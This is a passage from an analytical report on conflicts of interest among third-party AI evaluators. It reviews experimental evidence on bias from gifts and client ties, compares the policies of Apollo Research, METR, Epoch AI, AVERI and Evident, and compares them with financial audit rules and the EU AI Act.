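A third experiment used the same bargaining exercise with another 112 people and paid every agent a fixed fee. Some agents never met the person they represented, some sat beside that person but only exchanged paperwork, and others spent a few minutes chatting with them about home towns and hobbies. The sellers' agents again gave higher private estimates than the buyers' agents ($16.5 million versus $11.3 million), but getting acquainted did not significantly increase the bias.

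The agents who never met their client were off by $1.4 million in the client's favour, and those who did were off by $3.5 million. Even this difference could plausibly be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives little support to the worry that friendly relations with a developer's engineers will soften an embedded evaluator's report. But it doesn't rule that out, since a few minutes of conversation is very different from months in the same office.

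#### Other explanations

The agents had already argued for one side in public, and Moore and colleagues concede that some may have kept their private figures in line with that position to appear consistent. The agents had also seen their client's valuation before giving their own, and people's estimates tend to drift towards a number they have just read. The researchers tried to allow for this statistically, and the difference between the two sides remained. Either explanation would weaken the claim that the agents wanted their side to be right, but the estimates would still be skewed towards the client.

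AI evaluators don't normally begin by arguing the developer's case, so the experiment applies best to those that also advise a developer, sell it data or help promote its products. Even evaluators without such ties often start from the developer's own risk report, and may be drawn towards its conclusions for reasons unrelated to money.

### Small gifts at someone else's expense

*You Owe Me* (Malmendier and Schmidt, 2012) used laboratory experiments with 356 students in Munich to test whether small gifts change people's decisions.

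In the main experiment, a student chose between two products on behalf of another student, the client. Each product was a lottery with two equally likely payouts. The chooser received a wage of 20 tokens whichever product they picked, and the producer of the chosen product received 16. In each round, one producer could give the chooser a gift of two tokens, a tenth of the wage. Neither of them knew yet how good the products were, so the gift contained no information about quality.

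The researchers also removed any self-interested reason to return a favour. The players were anonymous, the groups changed after every round, and neither the producers nor the client ever found out what the chooser had picked.

The table shows the share of rounds in which choosers picked the product whose producer could give a gift. The middle column comes from a separate group in which nobody could give a gift.

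| Quality of that producer's product | Gift given | No gifts possible | Gift possible but not given |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 67.9% | 34.2% | 21.2% |
| Better by 2 points | 92.8% | 91.7% | 55.6% |
| Equal on average | 85.3% | 41.7% | 26.2% |
| Worse by 2 points | 47.1% | under 10% | almost never |
| Worse by 6 points | 48.6% | under 10% | almost never |

In the bottom row, the giver's product was so much worse that no sensible client would want it, whatever their attitude to risk. After receiving a gift, choosers picked it almost half the time. Without gifts, they made the choice the client would have made in 92% of rounds, so they understood the products.

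The students favoured the giver much less when their own money was at stake. In a version with no client, they kept whatever the lottery paid. A gift still made them somewhat more likely to choose the giver's product, but they picked it less than 5% of the time when it was worse by six points. An AI evaluator is closer to the student choosing for a client, since most of the harm from a lenient report falls on other people.

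The right-hand column is relevant to free computing credits because choosers penalised producers who could have given a gift and didn't, even when those producers had the better product. If only some developers give an evaluator free credits, the evaluator could be a little too harsh on the others as well as too lenient on those that gave.

#### Disclosure and smaller gifts

Malmendier and Schmidt then tested two common remedies, disclosure and limits on gift size. Choosers behaved much the same when the client was told who could give a gift, whether they had given it and which product the chooser had picked. When the gift was three times as large, choosers favoured the giver in 50% of cases, compared with 68% for the smaller gift. The researchers suggest that people feel less grateful for a larger gift because they expect the producer to hand it over.

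A limit that allows small gifts may therefore leave much of the problem unsolved. Both gifts in the experiment were small sums of money, so the results don't show that large gifts are safer.

The client could also offer the chooser a share of the profits, which reduced the effect of the gift, but clients did so only 30% of the time. When a client could have shared but didn't, the gift had an even stronger effect than before, and choosers picked a much worse product almost 70% of the time. An evaluator who feels badly treated by the people relying on the report might be easier to win over with a gift.

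These figures come from the 2012 working paper. The American Economic Association's summary of the published version, *You owe me* (2017), gives a larger total of 740 students and reports the same general pattern. The published abstract of Malmendier and Schmidt's *You Owe Me* (2017) is more cautious about remedies, saying that disclosure and size limits "may be ineffective", while the earlier abstract said that they were not effective.

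#### How much weight the gift experiment can bear

The effect is large, but the data are many decisions by a small number of people. Most of the 356 students played producers or clients, or took part in other versions of the experiment. Dividing the number of decisions by the 20 rounds gives 24 choosers in the main experiment and 12 in the version without gifts.

The students also had little else to respond to in the laboratory, so the gift stood out, and some may have guessed that the researchers expected a reaction. They had no professional reputation to protect and no reader who would look for mistakes. A professional evaluator might well resist a free dinner better than a student resists two tokens. The experiment does show that a gift can change decisions even when the recipient has no hope of another.

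Studies of doctors suggest that the effect also occurs outside the laboratory. Malmendier and Schmidt cite Wazana's 2000 review of 29 articles, which found that doctors who received gifts from drug companies prescribed more of those companies' drugs. This correlation has several possible explanations. Companies may concentrate their gifts on doctors who already like their products. A doctor who attends a sponsored conference may learn something useful about the drug, or may hope for another invitation. The experiment excluded these explanations, but it had to use a less realistic setting to do so.

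### Sponsorship and investment

The experiments provide much less evidence about sponsorship of research or a developer's investment in an evaluator. Researchers can't easily assign sponsors or shareholders at random, so they have to compare organisations that have such ties with those that don't.

If studies paid for by manufacturers reported good results more often than other studies, the sponsors might have influenced the researchers, or they might have paid only for studies of products that already looked promising. Convincing evidence would have to compare studies of the same product and check whether the sponsored ones used easier tests or drew more favourable conclusions from similar data.

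It is also hard to tell whether an investment has biased a judgement. A credit-rating agency might give higher ratings to companies in which its largest shareholder has invested as a favour to the shareholder, or because the agency and the shareholder both noticed that the companies were safer than they looked. If those companies later defaulted more often than others with the same rating, favouritism would be the more likely explanation.

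The same checks would work for AI benchmarks. Epoch made one attempt by comparing FrontierMath problems that OpenAI could see with ones it could not, though this tests the effect of access to the answers more than the effect of the funding.

Industry funding isn't always harmful. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* cites work from other fields finding that research output rose with industry funding up to a point, after which the benefit disappeared. Higher output doesn't show that research is honest, but an evaluator that refuses every grant may do less work.

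The case against a developer owning part of an evaluator therefore depends more on the incentives described earlier than on experiments. Those incentives are strong enough to take seriously, but it would be wrong to quote the auditors' eight points, or the doubling in the gift experiment, as an estimate of how an investment would affect an evaluator's judgements.

### Can people discount their own stake?

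Some employees of AI developers have publicly defended owning shares in their employer. They say they don't think about the shares when they argue for safety measures that would cost the company money. One argument is that someone driven by money would put far more effort into reducing their taxes than they do. Another is that living and working among people who believe in the company distorts their thinking much more than the shares do. Some have pledged part of their holdings to charity. Others accept that the shares create a conflict of interest but keep them because the money could do a lot of good or give their families security.

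Judges have made similar arguments. In 2004 the US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia refused to withdraw from a case involving Vice President Dick Cheney, a friend who had recently taken him duck hunting. Scalia replied that the country was in serious trouble if people could reasonably think a justice could be bought so cheaply. Moore and colleagues cite this reply as an example of a misunderstanding, because Scalia was answering a charge of bribery, whereas they were worried about an influence he might not have noticed.

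Their experiments give good reason to distrust what people say about their own bias. The agents in the bargaining exercise badly underestimated theirs and had little idea how accurate their estimates were. In the third experiment, 57% bet that their private figure was within $1.5 million of the experts' valuation, but only 25% were right. An employee may honestly say they never think about their shares and still be influenced by them.

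In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue that conflicts of interest can compromise professionals more than they realise, a process they call "moral seduction". *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) cites similar evidence from medicine, in studies of doctors who were biased by financial incentives but denied it.

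In the gift experiment, however, most students knew that the gift had influenced them. On average, the students estimated that they had made the client's preferred choice in 64.0% of rounds, and the true figure was 63.9%. When asked directly, 62.5% agreed strongly that the gift had influenced them, and only 20.8% denied it. The students also thought that the producers had given the gifts to influence them, but they still returned the favour.

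So people are sometimes aware of their bias, but noticing it doesn't always remove it. The students knew when they had favoured the giver because they could see which product was better, whereas an agent valuing a company had no correct answer to check against. AI evaluators are more often in the agent's position, because there may be no agreed answer to whether a developer's safeguards are adequate.

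Even the well-informed students thought better of themselves than of others, guessing that other choosers had served their clients in only 57.9% of rounds. Doctors in training seem to do the same. In a survey by Steinman and colleagues, which Malmendier and Schmidt cite, 39% believed that gifts from drug companies affected their own prescribing, but 84% believed they affected other doctors. Most doctors can't be less biased than most of their colleagues, so some must have been wrong about themselves or about the others.

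The shareholding employees' claim that their surroundings matter more than their shares is better supported. In the bargaining experiment, taking a side had a large effect on private estimates, while changing the financial reward had no detectable effect. But this is a reason to worry about an evaluator's surroundings as well as its shares. Pledging the shares to charity removes only part of the conflict, because someone who cares about the charity still wants the share price to rise.

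An evaluator who owns shares in a developer is probably more believable when warning about its product, because the warning will lose the evaluator money. Some people use this as an argument for letting evaluators keep their shares. But the shares also give readers one more reason to doubt a favourable report, which is the kind a developer is most likely to quote.

An individual evaluator may be able to ignore their shares in a developer, but they can't establish this by introspection, and readers have even less evidence.

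### How far the findings apply to AI evaluation

Computer programs grade many AI tests. If a model has to write software that passes a set of checks, an evaluator who favours the developer can't make faulty software pass. Ties are therefore less likely to bias this kind of grading than to bias an accountant's opinion.

But people decide what to put into the program and which results to publish. On the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, users vote between answers from two models. Singh and colleagues, cited by Dave and colleagues, documented that Meta privately tested 27 variants of a model there before releasing Llama 4. In Singh's simulations, testing 20 variants raised the expected best score by about 50 points.

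The gain comes from luck. Suppose that a developer submits N equally good variants, and that their scores vary by chance around an average of μ with a standard deviation of σ. Dave and colleagues approximate the expected highest score as:

μ + σ√(2 ln N)

For 20 variants this gives a bonus of about 2.4σ. The formula overestimates the bonus for small numbers of variants, and if the scores follow a normal distribution the true figure is nearer 1.9σ. A developer that can submit 20 variants and publish only the best therefore has an advantage over one that submits a single model, even though every score is correct. There is no evidence here that Meta got its private tests in return for money, but an evaluator that wanted to please a sponsor could do so by allowing it more attempts.

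The gift experiment is probably most relevant to rankings like this, because the choosers had to favour one producer over another. In most safety evaluations, the evaluator decides whether a single developer's evidence is good enough. The auditors faced a similar decision, so their results are a better guide to how an evaluator might review a developer's risk report.

AI evaluators also have protections that the participants lacked. They usually work in teams, many publish their methods, and an organisation that misses an obvious danger may lose its reputation. Moore and colleagues doubt that such pressures cancel out bias in practice. They argue that a client's displeasure is immediate, while punishment for a bad audit is distant and uncertain. This applies to AI evaluation too, particularly when confidentiality prevents outsiders from checking the evidence. However, competing evaluators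 and critics read the most prominent AI reports closely, perhaps more closely than anyone reads an ordinary company audit.

It seems likely that gifts and client relationships sometimes bias AI evaluations where the evidence is ambiguous, but nobody knows how often or by how much. The evidence is weaker for shareholdings, and weaker still for investments in the evaluator. The auditors became more lenient when they merely read that the company had hired them, so an evaluator that charges the developer a fee would still be exposed to this bias even if it refused all gifts, grants and investments.

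## What do evaluators' own policies forbid and allow?

AI evaluators disagree about what they can safely accept from developers. Apollo Research charges developers for evaluations but refuses their grants and investments. METR accepts no money from developers, though it uses a lot of free computing from them. Epoch AI does paid work for several developers and discloses it publicly.

Evident, which ranks the world's largest banks on their use of AI, is a useful comparison because its rules cover staff as well as funding. Employees may not exchange gifts with the ranked companies or own stock in individual ranked companies, under Evident's *Principles of Independence*. Neither Apollo nor METR mentions gifts in the summary of its conflict-of-interest policy.

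The table compares the four organisations' public statements. A dash means the statement doesn't cover the item, though the organisation may still have a rule on it. Apollo describes its published clauses as "some details" of an internal policy, and METR's statement summarises a longer policy.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Epoch AI | Evident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fees | Charges a fair market price, never dependent on the result | Takes none for risk assessments | Charges at least what consultants charge | Ranked banks may be clients |
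| Grants and investments | Refuses them from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate | Has taken no funding from AI companies | Accepts funding from AI companies | Has investors, who have no say in the research |
| Gifts | — | — | — | Staff may not accept or offer them |
| Sponsorships | — | Has taken no funding from AI companies | Accepts them and promises to disclose them | — |
| In-kind support | — | Accepts free access and tokens | — | — |
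| Shares | Staff with a financial interest sit out that evaluation | — | Invests some of its own funds in AI and chip stocks | Staff may not own stock in individual ranked companies |
| Donations from developers' employees | — | Refuses them | — | — |
| Disclosure | — | Reports conflicts it could not mitigate | Discloses industry sponsorship and data access | — |
| Enforcement | — | — | — | — |

### Apollo's four clauses

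Apollo's first clause rules out work "where compensation is contingent upon the outcome", so a developer can't offer Apollo a bonus for a clean report or withhold payment for a bad one. Read literally, the clause also rules out bounties, which companies commonly pay to outsiders for each computer security weakness they report. A bounty would give an evaluator the opposite incentive, to present doubtful weaknesses as real.

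The clause can't do much about the hope of repeat business, since no contract makes rehiring depend on a good report.

The next clause bans "miscellaneous grants or investments" and sets no minimum amount, so it rules out a $500 grant as well as a $5 million one. This makes the rule easy to apply, since nobody has to decide how large a grant must be before it matters.

The ban applies only "outside of those contracts", so a developer could put extra money inside the evaluation contract. If a developer paid $1 million for an evaluation worth $400,000, the extra $600,000 would work like a grant. Apollo's request for "fair market value" should prevent this, since a price can be unfair by being too high. But outsiders can't easily tell what the market price is, because the field has few evaluators and most contracts are confidential. Apollo also says only that it "generally" asks for fair market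 value, so it may sometimes work for less or for nothing.

Gifts and sponsorships don't appear in the clause. A developer's payment towards an Apollo conference could count as a miscellaneous grant, especially if the developer got little in return. But a developer that got its logo on the stage and a speaking slot could say it had bought advertising. It's also unclear whether free computing credits would count as a grant. The word "miscellaneous" suggests that Apollo wanted a broad rule, and Apollo might well refuse all of these in practice, but a developer couldn't be sure of that from the policy.

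Ordinary sales are a larger gap in Apollo's rule. If an evaluator sold a developer monitoring software or advice on a safety policy, the payment would be neither a grant nor an investment. A rule with the same wording would therefore have allowed Scale AI to sell training data to the companies whose models it ranked, even though it would have stopped Meta from buying 49% of Scale.

#### Who has to step aside?

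Apollo's third clause recuses any staff member "considered to have a financial interest" in the organisation under evaluation, but it doesn't specify who decides or what counts as an interest. An engineer with $500,000 of a developer's shares clearly has one, but it is less clear whether the clause covers an engineer whose husband owns the shares, or one who holds them only through an index fund.

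The recusal covers only "that specific evaluation". An employee with shares in Anthropic couldn't help evaluate Anthropic's model but could apparently help evaluate OpenAI's. The two companies compete for customers, so a harsh report on OpenAI might make the employee's shares more valuable. This effect is probably small, but a stricter rule could also bar the employee from evaluating direct competitors. There are so few leading developers that this might leave the employee with very little to evaluate.

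The fourth clause says that Apollo won't accept work that "would result in a misrepresentation of our research". Apollo would therefore have to turn down a two-day test if it could tell that the developer planned to use it to advertise a model as "independently tested for deception". The clause is less useful if the developer quotes only the most flattering sentence of a finished report, because by then Apollo has already accepted the work.

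#### What a reader can check

A reader of an Apollo report has few ways to check that Apollo followed its policy. The published clauses don't require Apollo to name the people it recused, or even to disclose that it recused anyone. They also don't specify who investigates a suspected breach or what happens to an employee who hides a shareholding.

Apollo's publishing rules make disclosure less likely by default. Every new project starts at the highest level of confidentiality, and anyone who wants to share more has to justify it. Apollo adopted this approach because some of its research could be dangerous if misused. But a statement that two employees with shares took no part in an evaluation wouldn't help anyone misuse a model, so Apollo could publish it safely.

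### METR's refusal of company money

METR's rule about money is broader than Apollo's and easier to understand. A refusal of all company funding should cover grants and sponsorships without having to define either. But METR says only that it has not accepted such funding, without promising to refuse it in the future.

METR's public funding includes support from the UK AI Security Institute and a small contract to advise the European AI Office, which supervises some of the developers METR assesses. Public funders may prefer certain findings, but they don't profit from a model's sales.

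METR promises to mitigate other conflicts "where possible" and to disclose "any unmitigated conflicts" in the relevant report. For example, if the only METR employee who understood a developer's monitoring system were married to one of the developer's engineers, METR might still use that employee, but the report would have to disclose the marriage.

But METR decides which conflicts it has mitigated. If it took that employee off the work, it might consider the conflict mitigated and leave it out of the report. That would often be reasonable, but a reader might still want to know about the conflict, particularly if the employee had helped design the tests before stepping aside.

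METR also discloses which developers cooperated with it, by labelling each assessment on its home page as either a partnership or a project with no company involvement. In the autumn of 2026, 19 of the 22 listed assessments were partnerships. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and the Qwen family. The labels do not show how much the developers' help was worth.

Disclosure can also cover developers' influence over publication. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers an assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. In an opening statement about redactions, METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, it left out no information from any of the companies that was important to its conclusions. A similarly short statement could cover money and gifts.

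#### The free tokens

The main exception to METR's refusal is free use of developers' models. METR names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and xAI as companies that have provided access and tokens. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an earlier METR statement that companies had given it "compute credits to support evaluation research".

Some of this support continues when no evaluation is under way. METR has acknowledged that several developers gave it ongoing free access for general research, and described this access as one of its conflicting incentives.

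METR calls the free tokens "significant" but doesn't give their value, which makes it difficult to judge how much it depends on them. For example, an evaluator that spends $20 million a year could easily replace $200,000 worth of free tokens, but losing $5 million worth would mean cancelling research or dismissing staff. Either amount could fairly be called significant. Readers could judge METR's dependence if it published the yearly value of the tokens from each developer, at the price an ordinary customer would pay.

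METR also has good reasons to accept the tokens. It can't use them to pay salaries, and they cost the developer less to provide than they would cost METR to buy. Research on how to test AI agents requires running many of them, and paying full price would send donors' money to the companies METR assesses.

Even so, free tokens from developers leave evaluators more money for hiring. Donors could pay for the computing instead, as Coefficient Giving did when it gave Epoch AI $600,000 for a "compute budget" in July 2026.

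### Donations from developers' employees

METR used to accept donations from employees of AI developers, and in about 2025 it was still open to them within limits. For example, it excluded donations from senior decision-makers, and employees' donations had to make up less than half of its funding.

Excluding senior staff ruled out the donors who could most easily reward or punish METR by having their company give or withdraw access. The limit of one half was much looser. Under such a rule, an evaluator with income of $20 million could have received almost $10 million from developers' employees. A limit on the combined total would also have allowed most of that money to come from the staff of a single developer.

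METR has since stopped accepting these donations. *Why donate?* says that METR "cannot accept donations made by or at the direction of frontier AI company ...". The rule makes no exception for small amounts or junior staff.

If METR relied on donations from developers' employees, it would have an indirect interest in those developers' success, even without owning their shares or taking money from the companies. Employees of successful developers can become very rich through their shares, so a finding that reduced a developer's value could also reduce what these donors had to give. This would be true even if the donors didn't want influence. An engineer who gives METR $1,000 probably doesn't, and may be giving because METR criticises AI companies.

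The phrase "at the direction of" matters because large donors often give through intermediaries. In the United States, many use a donor-advised fund, an account run by a charity that legally owns the money but normally gives it where the donor suggests. Epoch AI lists three donations through such funds, the largest for $600,000. Without the phrase, a developer's employee could put shares into a fund and have the fund pay METR, and the rule wouldn't apply because the donation would come from a charity.

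METR's wording still doesn't cover outside investors or former employees, who may have kept their shares. An employee's spouse can also give, as long as the employee didn't direct the gift. METR may deal with these cases in other ways, and it can't investigate every donor's family. But an investor with a large stake would have a stronger reason to want a favorable report than a junior employee who joined last month.

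#### How would METR know?

METR recommends that most donors give through the donation platform every.org, which passes donations to METR in batches, with no restrictions on how METR may spend them. A batch could therefore include a gift from a developer's employee.

Every.org's page for METR repeats the ban and shows some donors' names, but not where they work. Neither that page nor METR's own donation page explains how anyone checks a donor's employer. Unless Every.org collects this information or gives METR the names to look up, the ban relies on employees reading the notice and obeying it.

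That is probably enough for small donations. METR's staff can't feel grateful to a donor they can't identify, or worry about losing one, so an anonymous $200 donation that arrives in a batch is unlikely to affect a report. Most people who care enough to donate would presumably also respect METR's rule.

Large donations are riskier, because the donor is likely to contact METR or mention the gift later. METR could ask anyone who gives more than, say, $5,000 to confirm that they don't work for a frontier developer and aren't giving on behalf of someone who does. It would also need to say which companies count as "frontier", since an employee of a chip manufacturer or a small AI company might not know whether their employer does.

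The ban doesn't seem to have left METR short of money. METR's *Updates* report commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Smaller evaluators might find the same rule much harder to afford.

### AVERI accepts credits but no cash

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which launched in January 2026 to promote outside auditing of AI developers, has made a similar choice. It accepts credits for using developers' models but no cash from the developers, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026), a summary of an interview with Brundage. Brundage describes AVERI in *The Launch of AVERI* as a non-profit think tank that he co-founded in 2025.

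AVERI's funding matters more because it has evaluated a model as well as written about auditing. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes AVERI's test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which used unpublished questions from a set designed to measure safety. The test ran in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that protects the data inside it. AVERI and Google first approved the code that would run there, and a hardware check confirmed that the code in the enclave was the approved version. The encrypted questions and the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) then entered the enclave.

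This arrangement kept Google's model and AVERI's questions confidential during the test. Google therefore couldn't prepare the model for those questions, as some readers feared OpenAI might do with FrontierMath. But AVERI alone decrypted and graded the results, so the enclave couldn't prevent lenient grading. A technical safeguard like this limits what the developer can do, but an evaluator still needs a policy on its own conflicts of interest.

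A rule about developers' money also doesn't cover ties that people bring from earlier jobs. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that Brundage was head of policy research at OpenAI. Experience at a developer is useful to an auditor and isn't itself a financial interest, but any evaluator that recruits from developers needs to ask new staff whether they still own shares and decide how to handle any they have.

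### Epoch AI relies on disclosure

Epoch AI's published rules don't rule out any kind of funder. Epoch considers its editorial independence, whether a partner makes important decisions about AI, and whether Epoch can publish the work. It prefers projects with public results but makes exceptions, for example when it advises governments on sensitive subjects.

Epoch also tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants do, so that it doesn't accidentally subsidise its partners. This rule sets a minimum price but no maximum, so unlike Apollo's "fair market value" standard, it would not exclude a developer that wanted to pay far too much.

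Epoch also says that it puts any profit back into its mission, mainly by subsidising its public research. Paid work for developers therefore helps fund research in which those developers have no part, and some of that research might lose funding if a developer stopped hiring Epoch.

Epoch relies on disclosure to make up for this freedom, but it discloses more about its donors than about its clients. It publishes donations of $70,000 or more, usually with the amount, and lists its paid work without amounts. For example, it discloses that Sentinel Bio, a funder interested in biological risks, gave it $85,000 in September 2025, but not what OpenAI paid for FrontierMath.

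Epoch's list doesn't show how much each developer pays, which anyone worried about developers' influence would need to know. A $30,000 job and a $3 million job would look the same, although only the larger one would give Epoch much reason to fear losing the client. Developers may not want competitors to know what they pay, but Epoch could instead publish broad ranges or the share of its income from each developer.

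The list also leaves out in-kind support. For example, OpenAI's entries don't include the computing credits that Epoch used to test GPT-5, so someone who read only the list would underestimate the connection between Epoch and OpenAI.

Investment firms that hire evaluators can also have money at stake. Epoch has worked for the hedge fund firm Bridgewater and for an investment arm of Sequoia Capital. Such firms may own shares in AI companies or bet against them, but they are also paying for accurate forecasts, because a flattering one could lose them money. A developer that wants to advertise a benchmark score has less reason to want accuracy.

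### What Evident does differently

Evident bans gifts and individual shareholdings but does business with some of the banks it ranks. To limit the effect of that business on its rankings, it separates its researchers from its commercial department. The researchers take no part in commercial decisions, though they may explain technical details of the ranking to clients. Evident also says that a bank doesn't have to be a client to be included. METR refuses companies' money, but its summary doesn't mention gifts or staff shares.

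Evident also has investors. It says they have no influence over its research, because its chief executive and co-founder control the board and own most of the shares. A developer that bought a minority stake in an AI evaluator might accept the same terms. The developer couldn't outvote the founders, but the founders would still hope for further investment.

AI evaluators could easily copy Evident's ban on gifts. It fits in one sentence, costs almost nothing, and saves staff from deciding whether a particular dinner is too expensive. It also applies to gifts that staff give, so an Evident employee can't try to win a bank's business with football tickets. An AI evaluator would need an exception for things the work requires, such as a desk in the developer's office or a laptop with access to the developer's internal systems.

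Evident's ban on shares is also sensibly worded. It applies to "individual companies", so staff can presumably still own an ordinary fund that includes some banks. METR's *Careers* page lists a 401(k), the standard American workplace retirement plan, and people usually invest such plans in funds. A ban on every indirect interest could force METR's staff to avoid a large part of the stock market, for very little benefit.

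Evident's rule would be harder to apply to people who come from AI developers. Shares in a large bank trade every day, so a new Evident employee can sell them within a week. A researcher who leaves an AI developer may be unable to sell their shares for a time, and an AI evaluator with Evident's rule would have to turn them away or wait to hire them. Apollo's recusal clause lets it hire them at once and keep them off evaluations of their former employer.

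Evident can also be strict because it uses only public data, so a bank that is unhappy with its rank can't retaliate by withholding access. AI evaluators depend on developers for access, so they have more reason to accept favours that come with it and to worry that refusing will give offence.

### Common rules for the whole field

So far, each evaluator has set its own limits and can change them at any time. METR tightened its rule on donations but could loosen it again if it ran short of money. A developer can compare policies and prefer the evaluator whose rules suit it best.

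A common standard could reduce both problems. METR says on its careers page that it contributed to AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for third-party evaluations. The Forum's later open letter on embedded evaluators directly addresses ownership, other business and payment that depends on the findings.

Apollo's published clauses already meet the condition on payment, and its ban on investments should keep developers from becoming owners of Apollo. The clauses don't rule out other business with a developer. METR avoids such business by taking no money from AI companies.

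However, the letter is a request, and signing it doesn't give anyone the power to inspect an evaluator's accounts or question its staff about their shares. Financial auditors have to answer such questions because regulators can fine them or stop them from working.

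## What do audit rules and AI laws require?

Financial auditing has the most detailed limits on what an assessor may own or accept. These limits apply to accountants and don't bind METR or Apollo, but Illinois and California referred to auditing standards in the AI audit laws they passed in 2026.

### Shares in the client

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) decides who may audit publicly traded companies. Its *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants* (Rule 2-01) combines a general test with a list of forbidden ties. An auditor fails the general test if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would conclude that the auditor couldn't judge the client's accounts impartially. The test therefore covers independence in appearance as well as in fact. The SEC's 2020 amendments to the rule cite a 1984 Supreme Court opinion, which held that accounts must be accurate and that "the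 public must also perceive them as being accurate".

The rule also covers ties unrelated to the accounts. The Center for Audit Quality's *CAQ Alert 2021-02* (2021), which explains the rule to American audit firms, reminds them to consider every relationship with the client, its managers and its directors. The SEC's guiding principles start with whether a relationship gives the auditor a mutual or conflicting interest with the client. They also cover auditors who check their own work, act as the client's managers or argue the client's case.

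Audit rules bar an auditor from having any direct financial interest in a client, even a single share, or an indirect interest that is material, which roughly means large enough to matter. But a partner can keep $300,000 in an index fund that includes the client, because the rules exempt anyone who owns 5% or less of a diversified fund.

The ban on direct holdings applies to the audit firm and to what the SEC calls "covered persons". Covered persons include the audit team, the managers above it up to the firm's chief executive, the partners in the lead partner's office, and any partner or manager who has done ten or more hours of non-audit work for the client. The holdings of their spouses and dependants count as their own. A junior tax adviser in a distant office who has never worked for the client may own up to 5% of its shares.

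Apollo's published clause recuses only the person who owns the shares, whereas under the SEC's Rule 2-01, one covered person's shares can disqualify the whole audit firm. The SEC makes an exception if the person didn't know about the problem, the firm had proper internal checks, and it corrected the breach promptly.

#### How long the restriction lasts

An auditor must stay independent throughout the "audit and professional engagement period". This includes the period the accounts cover and the time from the first contract, or from the start of the work if that is earlier, until the auditor and client end their relationship. If a firm signs a contract in March 2028 to audit a company's accounts for 2027, the period starts on 1 January 2027, fourteen months before the firm signed.

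The SEC allows a firm to take on a new audit client whose shares it or its covered persons held, if they sell the shares before the firm signs the contract or starts work. This exception doesn't cover joint ventures with the client, so one that ended on 31 December 2027 would still prevent the firm from auditing the 2027 accounts. Someone who inherits the client's shares, or receives them as an unsolicited gift, must dispose of them within 30 days.

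#### When the client invests in the auditor

Rule 2-01 also forbids the client from investing in its auditor. If Scale AI had been Meta's accountant, it would have lost its independence as soon as Meta agreed to buy 49% of it, and a 1% stake would have had the same effect.

An audit firm also may not go into business with its client. It may sell the client professional services that the law allows, and it may buy the client's products as an ordinary customer. By analogy, an AI evaluator could buy tokens from a developer at the price everyone else pays. Accepting large quantities of free tokens would be harder to defend, at least if the evaluator used them for something other than the evaluation.

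An auditor that breaks these rules can be fined or suspended, and the client may have to pay another firm to audit its accounts again. Both therefore have a strong reason to look for problems before they sign.

### Gifts and hospitality

Rule 2-01 sets no specific limit on gifts or hospitality. The best model for such a limit is the code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), which professional bodies and regulators in many countries have adopted, sometimes with changes. Under the code, audit firms and audit team members may not accept gifts or hospitality from a client unless the value is "trivial and inconsequential". They must refuse even a trivial gift if the client intends it to influence them improperly.

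The code sets no monetary limit. It would allow coffee at a meeting but not a weekend at a golf resort, and accountants could disagree about an expensive lunch. The experiments by Malmendier and Schmidt don't establish where the limit should be, because their smaller gift was worth a tenth of the recipient's wage, which few auditors would call trivial.

The IESBA code treats shares much as the SEC does, banning direct interests and material indirect ones. Shares that a fund owns count as an accountant's direct interest if the accountant can influence which shares the fund buys. An ordinary saver in an index fund has no such influence, so their interest is indirect.

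The code also bars auditors from close business relationships with audit clients unless the relationship is insignificant and any financial interest in it is immaterial. Its examples include joint ventures, packages that combine the two companies' products, and arrangements in which one company sells the other's products. Accenture isn't Anthropic's financial auditor, but if it were, this rule would probably ban their joint business group, which shows how much stricter accounting is than AI evaluation.

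### Jobs and other services

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the collapse of Enron. Section 206 imposes a one-year cooling-off period when auditors move to senior jobs at their clients. A firm may not audit a company if the company's chief executive, chief financial officer, controller, chief accounting officer or anyone in an equivalent position worked for the firm and took part in the company's audit during the year before the new audit begins.

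An auditor can take a job with a client, but her old firm then can't audit that client for a while. This gives the firm a reason to discourage such moves, which it wouldn't have if the law punished only her. The restriction covers executives who oversee the accounts, because their former colleagues might trust them too readily. A similar rule for AI evaluators would need a different list of jobs, perhaps including the head of safety who approves the developer's risk report.

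Section 201 bars an audit firm from keeping a client's books, designing its financial information systems, valuing its assets, running its internal audits or acting as its manager, among other things. The client's audit committee must approve other non-audit services, such as tax advice, in advance. Many of the banned services would leave the auditor checking its own work. Scale AI had a similar problem when it ranked models that its own training data might have helped to improve.

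### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has special rules for "high-risk" AI systems, including some that employers use to choose staff and some that form part of medical devices. Organisations called notified bodies certify some of these high-risk systems. Under Article 31, a notified body must be independent of the company whose system it assesses, of any other operator with an economic interest in the system, and of the company's competitors.

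The SEC's Rule 2-01 does not specifically ban an auditor's ties to its client's competitors. If a developer owned half of an evaluator, a rule modelled on it would stop the evaluator from assessing that developer but might let it assess the developer's main rival, whereas Article 31 would rule out both assessments.

The managers and assessors of a notified body may not take a direct part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. They must also avoid any activity that might conflict with their independence, particularly consultancy. The article has no separate clauses on gifts, grants or staff shareholdings, though a large one would presumably breach this general duty.

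National authorities approve notified bodies and can suspend or withdraw that approval. These rules have applied since August 2025, while the main duties for companies that make high-risk systems start later. But Article 31 doesn't cover most of METR's and Apollo's work, because a general-purpose model isn't a high-risk system merely because it is powerful. Many companies that make high-risk systems can assess their own products without a notified body.

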